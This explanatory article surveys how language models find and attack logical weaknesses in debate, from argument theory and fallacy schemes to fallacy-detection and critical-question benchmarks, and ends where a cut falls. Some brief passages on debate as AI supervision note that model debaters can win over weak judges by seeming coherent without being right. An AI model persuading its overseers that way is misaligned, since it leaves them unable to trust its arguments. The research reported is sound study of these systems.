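# How language models find and exploit logical weaknesses in an opponent's arguments in debate

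## What debaters do and what makes an argument weak

In a debate, two sides argue for opposite answers to a question in front of a judge. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now debate each other and people. To do this, a model has to find the flaws in a speech it has just received and get the judge to see them. Philosophers developed most of the vocabulary for describing such flaws long before language models existed, and it applies to model debates with little change.

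### The setting

Competitive debaters argue over a motion, a statement that one side (pro) defends and the other (con) opposes. *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses 66 motions from Chinese-language tournaments. Some are about facts, some about the value of a thing, and some about policy, where the pro side proposes a course of action.

Their format has three stages. In the opening stage, each side writes its case alone, and con cannot see pro's. In the rebuttal stage, both sides can read everything so far and answer it. In the closing stage, each side sums up. Pro goes first in the rebuttals and con goes first in the closings, to balance the advantages of speaking order. The judge can be a person, a panel or another language model (an LLM judge). Zhang and colleagues used a panel of three experienced debate judges, who decided by majority, and, separately,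 an automatic scoring system.

A model needs little instruction to take part in a debate. In *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026), the prompt contains the motion, the assigned side, the speeches so far and a few instructions. The instructions are to defend the assigned side, respond to the previous speaker, reason clearly and not fabricate statistics. They don't explain how to find weaknesses in the previous speech.

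Researchers make models debate for different reasons. One is to rank the debaters by having them compete on contested motions, which have no answer key. Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban (2024), in *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates*, had nine models argue over 25 topics, such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels. Each pair debated each topic twice with the roles swapped, because one side may be easier to argue and the judge may favour whoever speaks first or last. IBM's Project Debater, an earlier system that relied on retrieving material instead of generating it, also debated contested motions.

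Other researchers use debate to improve answers. In this method, usually called multi-agent debate, several models work on the same problem, read each other's reasoning and revise their answers. The literature is now large enough for surveys such as *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), which cites work on topics from summary evaluation to detecting phishing websites. No model has to win, and one that drops its answer for a good reason has done the right thing. Under the scoring guide in *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026), a model that changes its position should identify the error it has corrected.

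The remaining use of debate is supervision, where a weaker judge rules on the work of stronger models in the hope that the debaters will expose each other's mistakes. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge marks each debater correct or incorrect separately and gives a confidence between 0.5 and 1. Both debaters can be wrong, and in one transcript the judge marked both incorrect, with a confidence of 0.7 for each.

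### The parts of an argument

A debater might support a policy motion by arguing, "Sales rose in cities that banned cars from their centres, so our city should ban them."

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as having premises that offer support to a conclusion. The car-ban argument has one stated premise (sales rose in those cities) and one conclusion (our city should ban cars from its centre). To get from one to the other, the speaker has to assume at least that the bans caused at least part of the rise, that our city resembles the others in whatever made the bans work, that higher sales are worth having, and that the ban's drawbacks would not outweigh the value of those sales. These are unstated premises, and logicians call an argument with a missing premise or conclusion an enthymeme.

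Even with the gaps filled in, the car-ban argument would be defeasible, meaning it may justify accepting the conclusion for now, but one new fact could undo that justification. In a valid deductive argument, true premises guarantee a true conclusion, and no new information can change that. Most policy arguments are defeasible, so there is usually something to attack.

### Where to attack

Modgil and Prakken's *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (2014) is a tutorial on a formal system for modelling arguments and the conflicts between them. The system distinguishes attacks by their target. Attacks on the car ban might go as follows.

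- **The conclusion** (a rebutting attack): "Our city should keep cars in the centre, because many patients have no other way to reach the hospital there."
- **A premise** (an undermining attack): "Sales did not rise. Those figures leave out all the shops that closed."
- **The inference** (an undercutting attack): "Sales rose just as fast over those years in cities that kept their cars."

The undercutting attack is the easiest to overlook. A debater who uses it accepts that sales rose and offers no reason against a ban, but challenges the reason for thinking the ban caused the rise.

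Modgil and Prakken give an example about a man called John. We saw John in Holland Park, in London, one morning, but Jan claims to have met him in Amsterdam at around the same time. Then we learn that John is a suspect in a robbery in the park that morning, and that Jan is his friend. We can no longer rely on the rule that witnesses usually speak the truth, although this new information doesn't show that John was in London.

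The formal system treats these attacks differently. An attack on a conclusion or a premise sets one claim against another, and it succeeds only if the argument under attack is not ranked above the attacking argument in the user's ranking. An undercutting attack succeeds regardless of the ranking. Something similar happens in an ordinary debate. When one side makes the hospital argument, the judge can weigh patients against shopkeepers. If the comparison with other cities holds up, the judge has nothing to weigh on the sales side until somebody repairs the link.

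There is a dispute about whether the inference is a separate target from the premises. One could add "the bans caused the rise" to the argument as a premise, and the comparison with other cities would then be an attack on that premise. Modgil and Prakken resist this, noting that some critics think such rewriting tends to give counterintuitive results, and they see merit in modelling how people jump to provisional conclusions. The choice makes little difference to a debater, because finding the unstated premise also shows where to undercut the inference.

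### Fallacies, schemes and critical questions

The car-ban argument looks much like a textbook fallacy, *post hoc ergo propter hoc* ("after this, therefore because of this"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of claiming that unemployment fell in the fourth quarter because the government abolished the petrol tax in the second. New machinery or foreign demand might explain the fall just as well. The entry's working definition of a fallacy is an argument that seems better than it is.

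Douglas Walton came to see most fallacies as bad uses of respectable forms of argument, which he called argumentation schemes. Walton, Reed and Macagno collected 65 of these schemes in *Argumentation Schemes* (2008). They point out that logic textbooks long treated appeals to experts as fallacies, although modern courts depend on expert evidence about ballistics and DNA. Each scheme comes with critical questions for judging whether a particular argument of that form is a good one.

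In the scheme for expert opinion, the arguer concludes that a claim is true because an expert in the subject asserted it on the basis of that expertise. Two of the scheme's critical questions are whether the person really is an expert in that subject and whether they were speaking in a professional capacity. If the answer to both is yes, the conclusion is presumed true, though other information can still override that presumption. If either question has no clear answer, the argument is weak. If the answer to either is no, the presumption no longer holds.

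*Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2024) sets out two other schemes that fit the car ban, along with the questions for each. The argument from cause to effect starts from a generalisation (when cities ban cars, sales rise) and applies it to the case at hand. Practical reasoning starts from a goal (higher sales), names a means to it (the ban) and concludes that the city ought to act. According to *A classification system for argumentation schemes*, both were among the five most common schemes in a database of about 660 annotated arguments, and those five made up 61% of all occurrences.

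| Scheme | Critical question | Applied to the car ban |
|---|---|---|
| Cause to effect | How strong is the generalisation? | Did sales rise in most cities with bans, or in a few? |
| Cause to effect | Could other factors interfere in this case? | Can shoppers reach our centre without a car? |
| Practical reasoning | Does the goal conflict with other goals? | Does the city also want easy access for disabled residents? |
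| Practical reasoning | Is there another way to reach the goal? | Would cheaper buses raise sales as much? |
| Practical reasoning | What are the consequences? | Would the traffic move to neighbouring streets? |
| Practical reasoning | Is the action possible? | Could the city enforce a ban? |

A debater can damage an argument without any evidence by asking a critical question. In the method that Walton and colleagues describe, the argument may fall if the question is appropriate and the proponent does not answer it. Calvo Figueras and Agerri note that a question can point towards a reason for rejecting the conclusion or undercut the link between premises and conclusion. Walton and colleagues admit that critical questions fit awkwardly into theories of argument, because the standard diagrams connect statements and a question is not a statement.

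Walton defined a fallacy as an argument, or something that purports to be one, that falls short of some standard of correctness, occurs in a dialogue, appears correct, and seriously obstructs the goal of the dialogue. Not every weak argument meets this definition. In *Why Fallacies Appear to be Better Arguments Than They Are*, Walton (2010) traced the appearance of correctness to mental shortcuts, which are quick and mostly reasonable but sometimes lead people to a conclusion that the evidence does not justify.

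Labeling an opponent's argument a fallacy therefore does not refute it. The philosopher Gerald Massey went further. He argued that showing an argument has a valid form proves it valid, but showing it has an invalid form does not prove it invalid, because valid arguments have invalid forms too. Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, who analyse fallacies in terms of probability, hold that an argument's strength depends on its content rather than its form. If sales had jumped within a month of the ban in fifty cities, and nowhere else, "sales rose after the ban" would be decent evidence that the ban raised sales. A debater who calls out "post hoc" still has to show what else could have raised them.

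### Bad arguments for true conclusions

Showing that an inference fails does not show that its conclusion is false. Even if the sales figures have nothing to do with cars, the ban might still be a good idea, say because it would clean the air. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a critic dismisses Thompson's proposal for some wetlands because Thompson was once arrested for hunting without a licence. That is a terrible reason to reject the proposal. The proposal may be very good, but it may also be poor for reasons the critic never gave.

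Aristotle defined a refutation as a proof of the contradictory of the opponent's thesis. Here the term has a weaker sense, and a refutation shows only that an argument fails to support its conclusion. The difference affects who should win. Zhang and colleagues told their human judges that both sides carry an equal burden of proof, so a con side that refutes the sales argument and adds nothing has not settled the motion. When the question has a known answer, a debater may defend the right answer with a bad argument, and an opponent who correctly exposes the flaw can push the judge towards the wrong answer.

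### Hidden intentions

People also speak of the hidden intention behind an argument, and they can mean very different things by it.

The weakness in an argument is often an unstated assumption. For example, Pro never states that the bans caused the rise in sales. The speaker may not have left the assumption out on purpose, or even noticed it. An opponent can find it from the words alone by asking what else must be true for the conclusion to follow.

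A statement can also have a tactical purpose. Perhaps pro opened with sales because the judge owns a shop, because pro will later ask traders to pay for new buses, or to keep the discussion away from displaced traffic. The Dutch theorist Frans van Eemeren calls this strategic manoeuvring, which speakers do through their choice of topic, adaptation to the audience and choice of presentation. He considers it legitimate unless it breaks the rules of reasonable discussion, in which case it is a fallacy. Identifying the purpose requires guessing the speaker's plans, and a single speech rarely provides enough evidence to confirm the guess.

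A debater may also conceal an aim to deceive, as when pro cites the figures knowing that they omit the shops that closed. In *Fallacies*, Walton (1998) allowed that some fallacies are careless errors, while others are techniques that one arguer uses more or less deliberately to fool another. A careless argument and a deceptive one can have identical wording, so a charge of deceit needs evidence about what the speaker knew. Even a well-founded charge does not refute the argument. For example, factory owners who publish studies of their own pollution have an obvious interest in the result, but the studies may still be sound.

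### Finding a flaw, persuading the judge, winning

If con raises the comparison with cities that kept their cars, it has found a real flaw. *Beyond Answer Sharing* measures this skill as rebuttal precision. A reply should address a specific argument, locate the exact error, explain why it is wrong and show what difference it makes. The measure is separate from whether the final answer is correct. But an LLM judge assigns the score, so a reply that only sounds precise might also score well.

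A debater can persuade a judge without being right. Moniri and colleagues concede that a weak judge, whether model or human, gives an advantage to models that are good at seeming coherent or factual. Some fallacies may depend on there being a judge. According to a recent account described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a fallacy is often aimed at a third party who doesn't know the details, while the opponent recognizes it immediately. If con declares that pro wants to abolish the car, pro knows that this is a distortion, but the judge may not.

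A side can win for reasons that have little to do with refutation. Moniri and colleagues had their judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, pick the main reason for each verdict from a list of six. The list included counterarguments, but clarity and coherence proved the most decisive. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) includes a scoring guide with six categories worth up to five points each: written clarity, organisation, evidence, argumentation, responsiveness and conduct. A side that got the minimum of one point for responsiveness and full marks for everything else would total 26 out of 30, which counts as "Good".

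## Recognising fallacies and weak sentences

A debater has to notice what is wrong with a speech before attacking it. In the simplest version of this task, which has no opponent or judge, researchers give a model a text and ask where the reasoning is bad and why.

Recognising fallacies and weak sentences involves three tasks, and a model can be good at one and poor at another. Detection means deciding whether a text contains a fallacy. Classification means naming the type, for example calling the car-ban argument *post hoc* rather than a hasty generalisation. Location means finding the sentence most open to attack, which matters once pro's speech runs to twenty sentences. A debater mainly needs detection and location, but much of the research measures classification, which is the easiest to score. The LoFa benchmark in *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026) tests whether a fallacy would persuade the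 model itself, which none of the three tasks measures.

### Which sentences people attack

Early work on locating weak sentences used arguments between people. *Detecting Attackable Sentences in Arguments* (Jo, Bang and colleagues, 2020) drew on posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users set out an opinion and invite others to change it. A poster who changes their mind awards the commenter a Δ. The researchers counted a sentence as attacked if a comment quoted it, and as successfully attacked if that comment, or a reply beneath it, won a Δ.

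Two of the researchers also read 156 attacks to identify the complaint in each. The most common complaint (19%) was that the sentence was true but did not support the main claim. The next most common were that the sentence overlooked cases pointing the other way (18%) and that it had exceptions (17%). Only 12% of the attacks challenged the sentence as false.

Jo and colleagues then measured which features of a sentence correlated with attacks. The features covered its subject, its tone, the kind of statement it made (such as a prediction or a personal story) and how much debate similar statements had drawn on Kialo, a website where people map out arguments. Commenters were more likely to attack negative sentences, but those attacks worked no better than others. A sentence with a citation had about half the odds of drawing an attack, but when commenters did attack one, the odds of changing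 the poster's mind were 17% higher than for other attacked sentences. For definitions, they were 32% higher. Jo and colleagues suggest that people change their views when someone undermines a fact they thought they had evidence for. These are correlations, and the commenters who attack citations may be better arguers.

Finally, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to pick the sentence in each post that was most open to attack. They compared it with three undergraduates, who read 100 posts each. BERT's top choice was a sentence that somebody had attacked 49.6% of the time, against 51.7% for the students and 35.9% for random choice. It was a sentence that somebody had attacked successfully 28.3% of the time, against 27.8% for the students and 18.9% for random choice. BERT roughly matched laypeople, but neither was very good at the task.

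A Δ means that a comment changed the poster's mind. A misleading comment can also do that, so a Δ doesn't prove that the sentence was flawed.

In *Argument Undermining*, Alshomary, Syed and colleagues (2021) used the same posts and added a step that generates the attack. They treated a post's title as its claim and each sentence as a premise. Their ranking model scores the weakness of each premise in light of the claim, then converts the scores within a post into shares that add up to 1. Training raises the shares of the sentences that commenters quoted, so the model learns which premises are weak relative to others in the same argument. It ranked an attacked sentence weakest 50.6% of the time, compared with 48.7% for Jo and colleagues' classifier.

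A text generator built on OpenAI's original GPT model then writes a counterargument to the premise ranked weakest. In one example, from a post defending income inequality, that premise is that being poorer does not entitle the writer to rich people's money. The generated reply moves loosely between incentives and generosity, and gives no reason why the poor might be entitled to anything.

### Breaking definitions into yes-or-no checks

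Researchers can instruct current models in the prompt instead of training a classifier. In *Follow My Lead*, Wang, Bansal and colleagues (2025) started from FALLACIES, an existing dataset that defines 232 types of fallacy. They had language models break each definition into yes-or-no questions, then corrected the questions by hand in three rounds. Each fallacy has a list of questions and the answers expected when it is present. The researchers prompt the model to go through the fallacies and report the first one for which every answer matches.

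The accent fallacy changes the meaning of a statement by moving the stress. For example, pro says, "We should not ban *delivery vans* from the centre," meaning that the ban should cover only cars. Con replies, "Pro says we should not ban delivery vans from *the centre*. So it wants to ban them everywhere else." The dataset has four yes-or-no checks for this fallacy, and the answer to all four must be yes.

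1. Does somebody make an original statement? Yes, pro's sentence about vans.
2. Does that statement stress something? Yes, "delivery vans".
3. Does somebody reinterpret it with the stress on a different word or phrase? Yes, con stresses "the centre".
4. Does the shift change the meaning? Yes. Pro was exempting vans from a ban on cars, and con has turned this into a plan to ban vans elsewhere.

The model should therefore report an accent fallacy. The last two answers are also more useful to pro than the label, because they contain the reply pro needs.

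Suppose instead that pro had said, "We should ban delivery vans only if they run on diesel," and con had quoted just the first five words. This is contextomy, or quoting out of context, which models often confused with the accent fallacy. The answer to the third check is now no, because con dropped words without moving the stress.

The checks can flag a sentence that contains no bad reasoning. If pro says, "I should have stressed *the centre*, because I would keep vans out of the park," all four answers are yes, but pro is only correcting itself.

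Wang and colleagues tested the method on 232 statements, one example of each fallacy. The baseline prompt included definitions of all the types. They also had the model classify each statement in stages, first as a formal or informal fallacy, then by family, and finally by specific type.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions of all types (baseline) | 42.2% | 44.0% | 43.5% |
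| Narrowing down in three stages | 25.9% | 25.9% | 24.6% |
| Yes-or-no checks | 55.2% | 36.6% | 39.2% |
| Checks plus a list of easily confused types | 62.9% | 47.8% | 52.2% |

The checks alone helped only Claude and made the other two models worse. One likely reason is that models do not carry out hundreds of checks when a single prompt asks for them all. When the researchers split the work into separate queries for 27 of the statements, accuracy rose from about 55% to 67%, but this took two days.

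Some of the gain in the bottom row, which looks like the best result, may not carry over to new statements. The researchers built the list of easily confused types from the models' mistakes in the baseline test, then tested the models on the same statements. If a model had answered "contextomy" when the right answer was the accent fallacy, the list could now direct it to the right answer.

### Extracting patterns from examples

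In *Beyond Logical Forms*, Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino (2026) had models work out what each fallacy looks like from examples rather than starting from definitions. The examples came from LOGIC, a dataset of 2,449 short examples from educational websites, sorted into 13 types of fallacy.

First, Llama 3.3 70B received each training example with its correct label and explained why the example commits the labelled fallacy. Then OpenAI's o4-mini read the examples and explanations for one fallacy type at a time and extracted the recurring patterns, keeping the connecting words and replacing the content with placeholders. The researchers tested different sets of patterns on separate validation data and kept the best, roughly three to six patterns per type. One pattern for a red herring (a change of subject) is "You asked about X, but I will tell you about Y." The patterns then go into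 the prompt of whichever model does the classifying.

All six models tested did better with the patterns than with a bare list of fallacy names. GPT-4o's score rose from 62.7% to 73.2%, and to 73.5% when it had to choose a matching pattern before answering. The researchers also ran o4-mini on Reddit comments and US presidential debates. The three datasets have different numbers of fallacy types, so scores are comparable only within a column.

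| What o4-mini's prompt contained | LOGIC | Reddit | Presidential debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the types | 61.7% | 82.8% | 67.3% |
| Definitions | 62.1% | 82.6% | 65.9% |
| Logical forms from a reference website | 63.2% | 84.7% | 70.7% |
| Patterns extracted from LOGIC | 72.2% | 84.7% | 65.5% |
| Patterns extracted from the dataset itself | as above | 83.8% | 74.1% |
| The most similar training example of each type | 70.2% | 81.9% | 81.7% |

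o4-mini can make most of the gain on LOGIC without patterns. When shown the most similar training example of each type, it came within two points, or about six of the 299 test examples. Combining patterns, examples and explanations gave the best LOGIC score, 74.2%.

The debate results are the most relevant here, and they are discouraging. Patterns learned from textbook examples did slightly worse than the bare names. The label "emotional language" applies to 62.5% of the debate test set, so a program that always chose it would have scored within three points of the patterns. Papadopulos and colleagues conclude that the patterns generalise fairly well. On a measure that gives rare types equal weight, the patterns scored higher than the names but lower than the website's logical forms.

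The patterns worked best for fallacies with a recognisable structure, such as circular reasoning. Scores were about 22% lower for a group of more context-dependent fallacies, including red herrings and equivocation (using one word in two senses).

### The same models on different tasks

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) assembles 46 tasks from 33 older datasets, so readers can compare detection, classification and location in the same models. It reports macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each label and then averages over the labels. A perfect score is 1. The table gives each model's best result from three prompt styles.

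| Task | Mistral 22B | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this forum post a personal attack? | 0.815 | 0.842 | 0.873 |
| Which of two assumptions makes this argument work? | 0.779 | 0.876 | 0.908 |
| Which of 13 fallacies is this? (LOGIC) | 0.368 | 0.427 | 0.514 |
| Does this claim need revising? | 0.296 | 0.484 | 0.451 |
| Where are the fallacies in this debate passage, and of what type? | 0.121 | 0.126 | 0.086 |

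The models did well on narrow questions with two options. They did very badly at finding the fallacies in a stretch of real debate, which is the task closest to what a debater does. A model gets credit on that task only if it marks exactly the same words as the annotators, so the models probably noticed more fallacies than they got credit for.

No model in the table reached 0.5 on weak claims, which is about what random guessing would score if both labels were equally common. But some claims in this dataset were revised because of typos or missing links, so it is not a clean test of logic.

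Llama's score on the 13 fallacies fell from 0.483 to 0.300 when the plain task description was extended to ask for step-by-step reasoning. This is weak evidence about whether reasoning helps, because Llama sometimes ignored the required answer format and Qwen ran out of space before answering in 78% of the argument-reasoning cases. The researchers assigned random labels to those unanswered cases. All the models in the benchmark date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

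### Why the scores can mislead

Some answers marked wrong are still reasonable. One example in LOGIC is the argument that there must be objective rights and wrongs, because otherwise nobody could condemn torturing babies for fun. The official label is "appeal to emotion". Llama's output was "false dilemma", with the explanation that the argument ignores other moral frameworks, such as relativism. ArgBench scores this answer as an error, but a debater could build a decent rebuttal on it.

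To measure how much overlap between fallacy types matters, Papadopulos and colleagues asked o4-mini for the five closest patterns. The correct label was its first choice 66.7% of the time, among its first two 75.1% of the time, and among all five 88.5% of the time. In one case, a doctor defends a drug because the department has used it for years with good results. The official label is irrelevant authority, but o4-mini's first choice was appeal to popularity. Categories in the FALLACIES dataset also overlap, since it lists appeal to anger and appeal to fear alongside appeal to emotion. If a prompt tells the model to stop at the first match, the order of the list can determine the answer.

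People also disagree about the labels. *MAFALDA* (2023) collects agreement figures from earlier datasets, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Annotators who only had to spot personal attacks reached 0.79. In a 2021 dataset covering several fallacies, where annotators looked for one type at a time, agreement was 0.515 overall and ranged from 0.38 to 0.64 by type. In *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (2025), two experts labelled texts with 20 types over several rounds and discussed their differences each time, but could not resolve all of them. Agreement in *Flee the Flaw* (2024) was lowest for faulty generalisations, partly because the arguments left so much unstated.

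For *CoCoLoFa* (2024), a dataset of news comments, crowd workers wrote comments containing a fallacy they had been told to use, but annotators sometimes found a different one. It is not obvious whether the writer's or the annotator's label should count as correct. A model with a perfect score on such data would have learned one group's judgements as well as the logic.

According to *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people gave hasty generalisations and false dilemmas relatively high marks for logic, while language models were most lenient towards appeals to nature and tradition. In a debate, a model that spots a false dilemma may therefore still have to spell out the missing option for a human judge.

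Fallacies are also easier to identify in textbook examples than in a debate. The examples are short, and every statement in LOGIC and in Wang and colleagues' test contains a fallacy, so a model never has to judge that a statement has none. An opponent's speech contains plenty of sound reasoning, and a debater who attacks it wastes time and loses credibility.

Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, looked at these false alarms. A fallacy can follow the same argumentation scheme as a sound argument, so a detector has to distinguish between citing a climatologist on the climate and citing a talk-show host. But two annotators went through 183 "no fallacy" texts from four benchmarks and found only three sound arguments that shared a scheme with one of the fallacies.

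The researchers therefore had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the missing arguments. For each fallacious text, it wrote two arguments on the same topic: a sound one with the same scheme, and one with a different scheme. A small classifier trained on CoCoLoFa wrongly flagged as fallacious 16.6% of the benchmark's own "no fallacy" texts, but 58.9% of the sound arguments that shared a scheme with a fallacy.

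The classifier had learned to recognise kinds of argument, but not to tell whether a particular argument was fallacious. This showed when Gemini replaced a fallacious argument with one that used a different scheme, such as replacing an appeal to authority with an argument about consequences. The classifier chose the fallacy associated with the new scheme 85.9% of the time, and the original fallacy 0.4% of the time. If careful writing had merely confused the classifier, it might have chosen any fallacy.

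Three annotators who did not know the classifier's answers checked 72 of Gemini's "sound" arguments for subtle fallacies and confirmed that 67 were sound. The classifier still flagged 56.6% of the confirmed arguments on CoCoLoFa topics. The researchers also found 13 similar sound arguments written by people, and the classifier flagged seven of them.

Large language models showed a smaller gap between the two kinds of text, but the gap depended on the prompt. When Singh and colleagues asked for the type of fallacy, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 24.1% of the benchmark's "no fallacy" texts and 37.6% of the sound arguments with a matching scheme. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 53.9% and 66.6%, while Qwen3.6-27B showed almost no difference. When the prompt asked only whether there was a fallacy, the gap reversed in all three models. With the original prompt, all three still tended to label a sound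 argument as the fallacy it resembled. The rates come from machine-written arguments, so we cannot infer from them how often a model would raise a false alarm in a real debate.

### Do better labels make better rebuttals?

None of the work on naming fallacies described above tests this. The closest evidence, from Alshomary and colleagues, concerns locating the premise to attack. They told their generator which premise a commenter had actually attacked, and compared its replies with those of a similar model trained without that information. By majority vote, three annotators preferred the targeted reply in 28 of 50 cases, both for relevance to the premise and for suitability as a counterargument. If neither model's replies were better, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance nearly half the time.

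Their full system, which has to find the weak premise itself, beat an earlier counterargument generator more clearly, scoring 2.65 out of 5 for correctness against 1.81. But the earlier system did not use a pretrained language model, so pretraining may explain the whole difference, rather than the choice of a weak premise to attack.

In an ArgBench experiment, Ajjour and colleagues trained Mistral 22B on argument-reasoning tasks, including fallacy detection, and then on writing counterarguments. It scored 0.800, compared with 0.825 when they trained it on counterarguments alone. Starting with other skills, such as extracting arguments from a text, gave almost the same result as starting with reasoning. But the score measures how closely a reply resembles one that a person wrote, so it could miss an improvement in the logic.

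Fallacy labels do seem to help models avoid fallacies in their own arguments. In *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation* (2024), adding the labels to training made a model's arguments modestly less fallacious. *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners* (2025) does the reverse, using counterarguments in its prompts to help a model label fallacies.

A direct test would have one model rebut the same speeches with correct labels, with wrong labels and with none. Judges who already knew the flaw in each speech could then check whether the rebuttal exposed it.

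## Exposing unstated premises and contradictions through questions

Many arguments fail because of an assumption the speaker never stated, and a program that ranks the stated sentences can't find it. A debater has to reconstruct the assumption or ask a question that exposes it.

### What speakers leave out

Speakers usually leave premises out to save time. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) gives the example of someone who says you should take an umbrella because the weather report predicts rain. The speaker doesn't mention that umbrellas keep people dry because listeners already know it.

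A doubtful premise can also go unchallenged when it is only implied. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) describes earlier research on Italian campaign slogans. Voters mostly did not object when a slogan implied that the Left would introduce property taxes or open the borders. When pilot versions stated the same claims outright, voters immediately resisted them and found them implausible. Stating an opponent's missing premise can therefore do much to weaken the argument.

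Con risks getting the premise wrong. If con says that pro "assumes shops matter more than patients", pro can deny this, and con has attacked a straw man. It is also easy to supply a safe but useless premise. Adding "if sales rose in cities that banned cars, our city should ban them" to the car-ban argument makes the conclusion follow, but it doesn't show con where the argument is weak.

Pastor and Oostdijk tried to avoid both problems by having annotators name the argumentation scheme behind a tweet and then write out everything the conclusion needed. Even so, the annotators' agreement on whether a tweet contained an argument with a missing part was only 0.516, where 1 would be perfect.

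Feng and Hunter automate the reconstruction of unstated premises. A language model (DeepSeek V3.2) takes an argument's premise and claim and writes one to three statements that link them. A parser turns all the statements into logical formulas, and a solver checks whether the claim now follows. The program treats similar phrases as equivalent, so "a tiger is walking" can support "a tiger is moving". An argument can pass this check even if the added premises are false or the speaker doesn't believe them.

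### The critical-question benchmark

A critical question lets a debater probe an assumption without claiming that the opponent holds it. In 2024, Calvo Figueras and Agerri proposed that language models should generate such questions, and they tested two small models, Llama 2 and Zephyr. The researchers could confirm only 28% of the models' 495 questions as relevant and valid. Zephyr did worse when the prompt included a definition of critical questions. A third of its questions were then generic enough to fit any argument, such as "What assumptions is the argument making?"

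A later, larger benchmark from the same researchers, *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025), uses 220 passages from four sources: the 2016 US election debates, related Reddit comments, the BBC programme *Moral Maze*, and online comments about airline policies. Each passage comes with about 22 questions. Some fill in Walton's templates for the relevant scheme, and Llama 3 70B wrote the others. Journalists and fact-checkers then labelled nearly 5,000 questions by whether someone could use them to undermine the passage's arguments.

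*Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from *Moral Maze* in which the speaker argues that money did not flow into industry because one form of capitalism did not generate "sufficient surpluses" in the developed world.

| Label | Meaning | Example, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | The answer could challenge an argument in the passage | What counts as "sufficient surpluses", and how would one measure them? |
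| Unhelpful | The question is valid, but its answer is unlikely to challenge anything | What does the speaker mean by "the developed world"? |
| Invalid | The question cannot challenge any argument in the passage | Does the argument support socialist policies? |

Annotators who marked a question invalid had to choose one of five reasons: its reasoning was poor, it was unrelated to the passage, it introduced a new concept, it was too general, or it did not criticise anything. Agreement between annotators was 0.54. The first two questions in the example both ask for a definition, which suggests why agreement wasn't higher.

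The benchmark labels a question "useful" if its answer could damage the argument, even if the speaker has an excellent reply. It therefore measures whether a model can find places where an argument might fail, not whether it can find real flaws.

Eleven models each wrote three questions for each of 34 test passages, and each model's score was the share of its questions that were useful. To score a question, the researchers used automatic methods to find a labelled question that asked for the same information, then copied its label. Questions without a match counted as not useful, so the scores are probably a little low. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, with 56.7% averaged over three matching methods. GPT-4o scored 53.7%, the much smaller Gemma 2 27B scored 53.4%, and the lowest score was 41.8%. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

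Half the questions from the two Qwen models followed one of two templates, asking either what evidence the speaker gives for a claim or how the speaker addresses a related matter. Claude also relied heavily on a question about evidence, but it was better at choosing which claim to ask about.

Calvo Figueras and Agerri also gave three models the annotation guidelines and had them label questions with no labelled examples to match against. Agreement with the human labels never rose above 0.1, which is close to chance. This result matters more for debate than the ranking does, because a debater also has to judge questions without labelled examples.

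### Writing eight questions and keeping three

Thirteen teams entered a competition based on the benchmark. Favero, Frases and colleagues (2025) won with a system, described in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*, that split the task between two language models, a Questioner and a Judge.

The Questioner writes four questions from the passage alone. It writes four more from a prompt that also includes the passage's argumentation schemes and the question templates for those schemes. The Judge reads all eight and picks the three most useful. If several questions overlap, the Judge is instructed to treat their shared point as important and keep the most relevant version.

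Mixing freely written questions with template questions makes sense because they cover different things. In the 2024 comparison, 16% of the valid questions that models wrote freely asked for a definition, while none of the template questions did. Template questions asked about exceptions far more often (18% against 3%). In a test with small models, Favero and colleagues found that 62.4% of the questions in the mixture were useful, compared with 57.7% when the prompt never included schemes and 56.5% when it always did. However, the dataset supplied the schemes, which a debater would have to work out from the speech.

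The Judge added little. With small models in both roles, 55.9% of questions were useful when three of the eight were picked at random, compared with 59.3% when the Judge picked them. A perfect selector would have reached 93.5%, so the Questioner had usually written at least three useful questions, but the Judge often failed to pick them. Another team had two models debate whether each question was useful while a third decided, which worked worse than asking one model.

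The winning entry used GPT-4o in both roles and scored 67.6%, against 62.7% for the runner-up, a difference of five questions out of 102 across 34 passages. The organisers' two baselines, which used plain prompts with smaller models, scored 52.9% and 44.1%. Automatic matching alone gave the winner 50.0%. Its score rose after the organisers read the questions that matched nothing on their list, so automatic matching can mark down a model for good questions that the list doesn't include.

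Calvo Figueras and colleagues also examined the passages on which the systems did worst. In one, Hillary Clinton says she stopped supporting an agreement once she saw the terms, without saying which agreement, and many systems made up the missing detail. In another, the moderator Lester Holt presses Donald Trump, and many systems wrote questions that challenged Trump instead of Holt, which in a debate would help the opponent's case.

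One team tackled both problems by removing the speakers' names and generating questions only from an extracted list of main points. None of its questions on the Holt passages made the mistake, but the team came last overall with 38.2%. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) describes an essay-feedback chatbot that reuses the winning design with a simpler safeguard. One of the chatbot's question generators looks for weak parts of the argument and must quote the words it asks about, which makes a generic question harder to write.

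### Which answer would sink the car ban?

Con could ask pro any of these questions about the car ban, and all three would probably count as useful in the benchmark.
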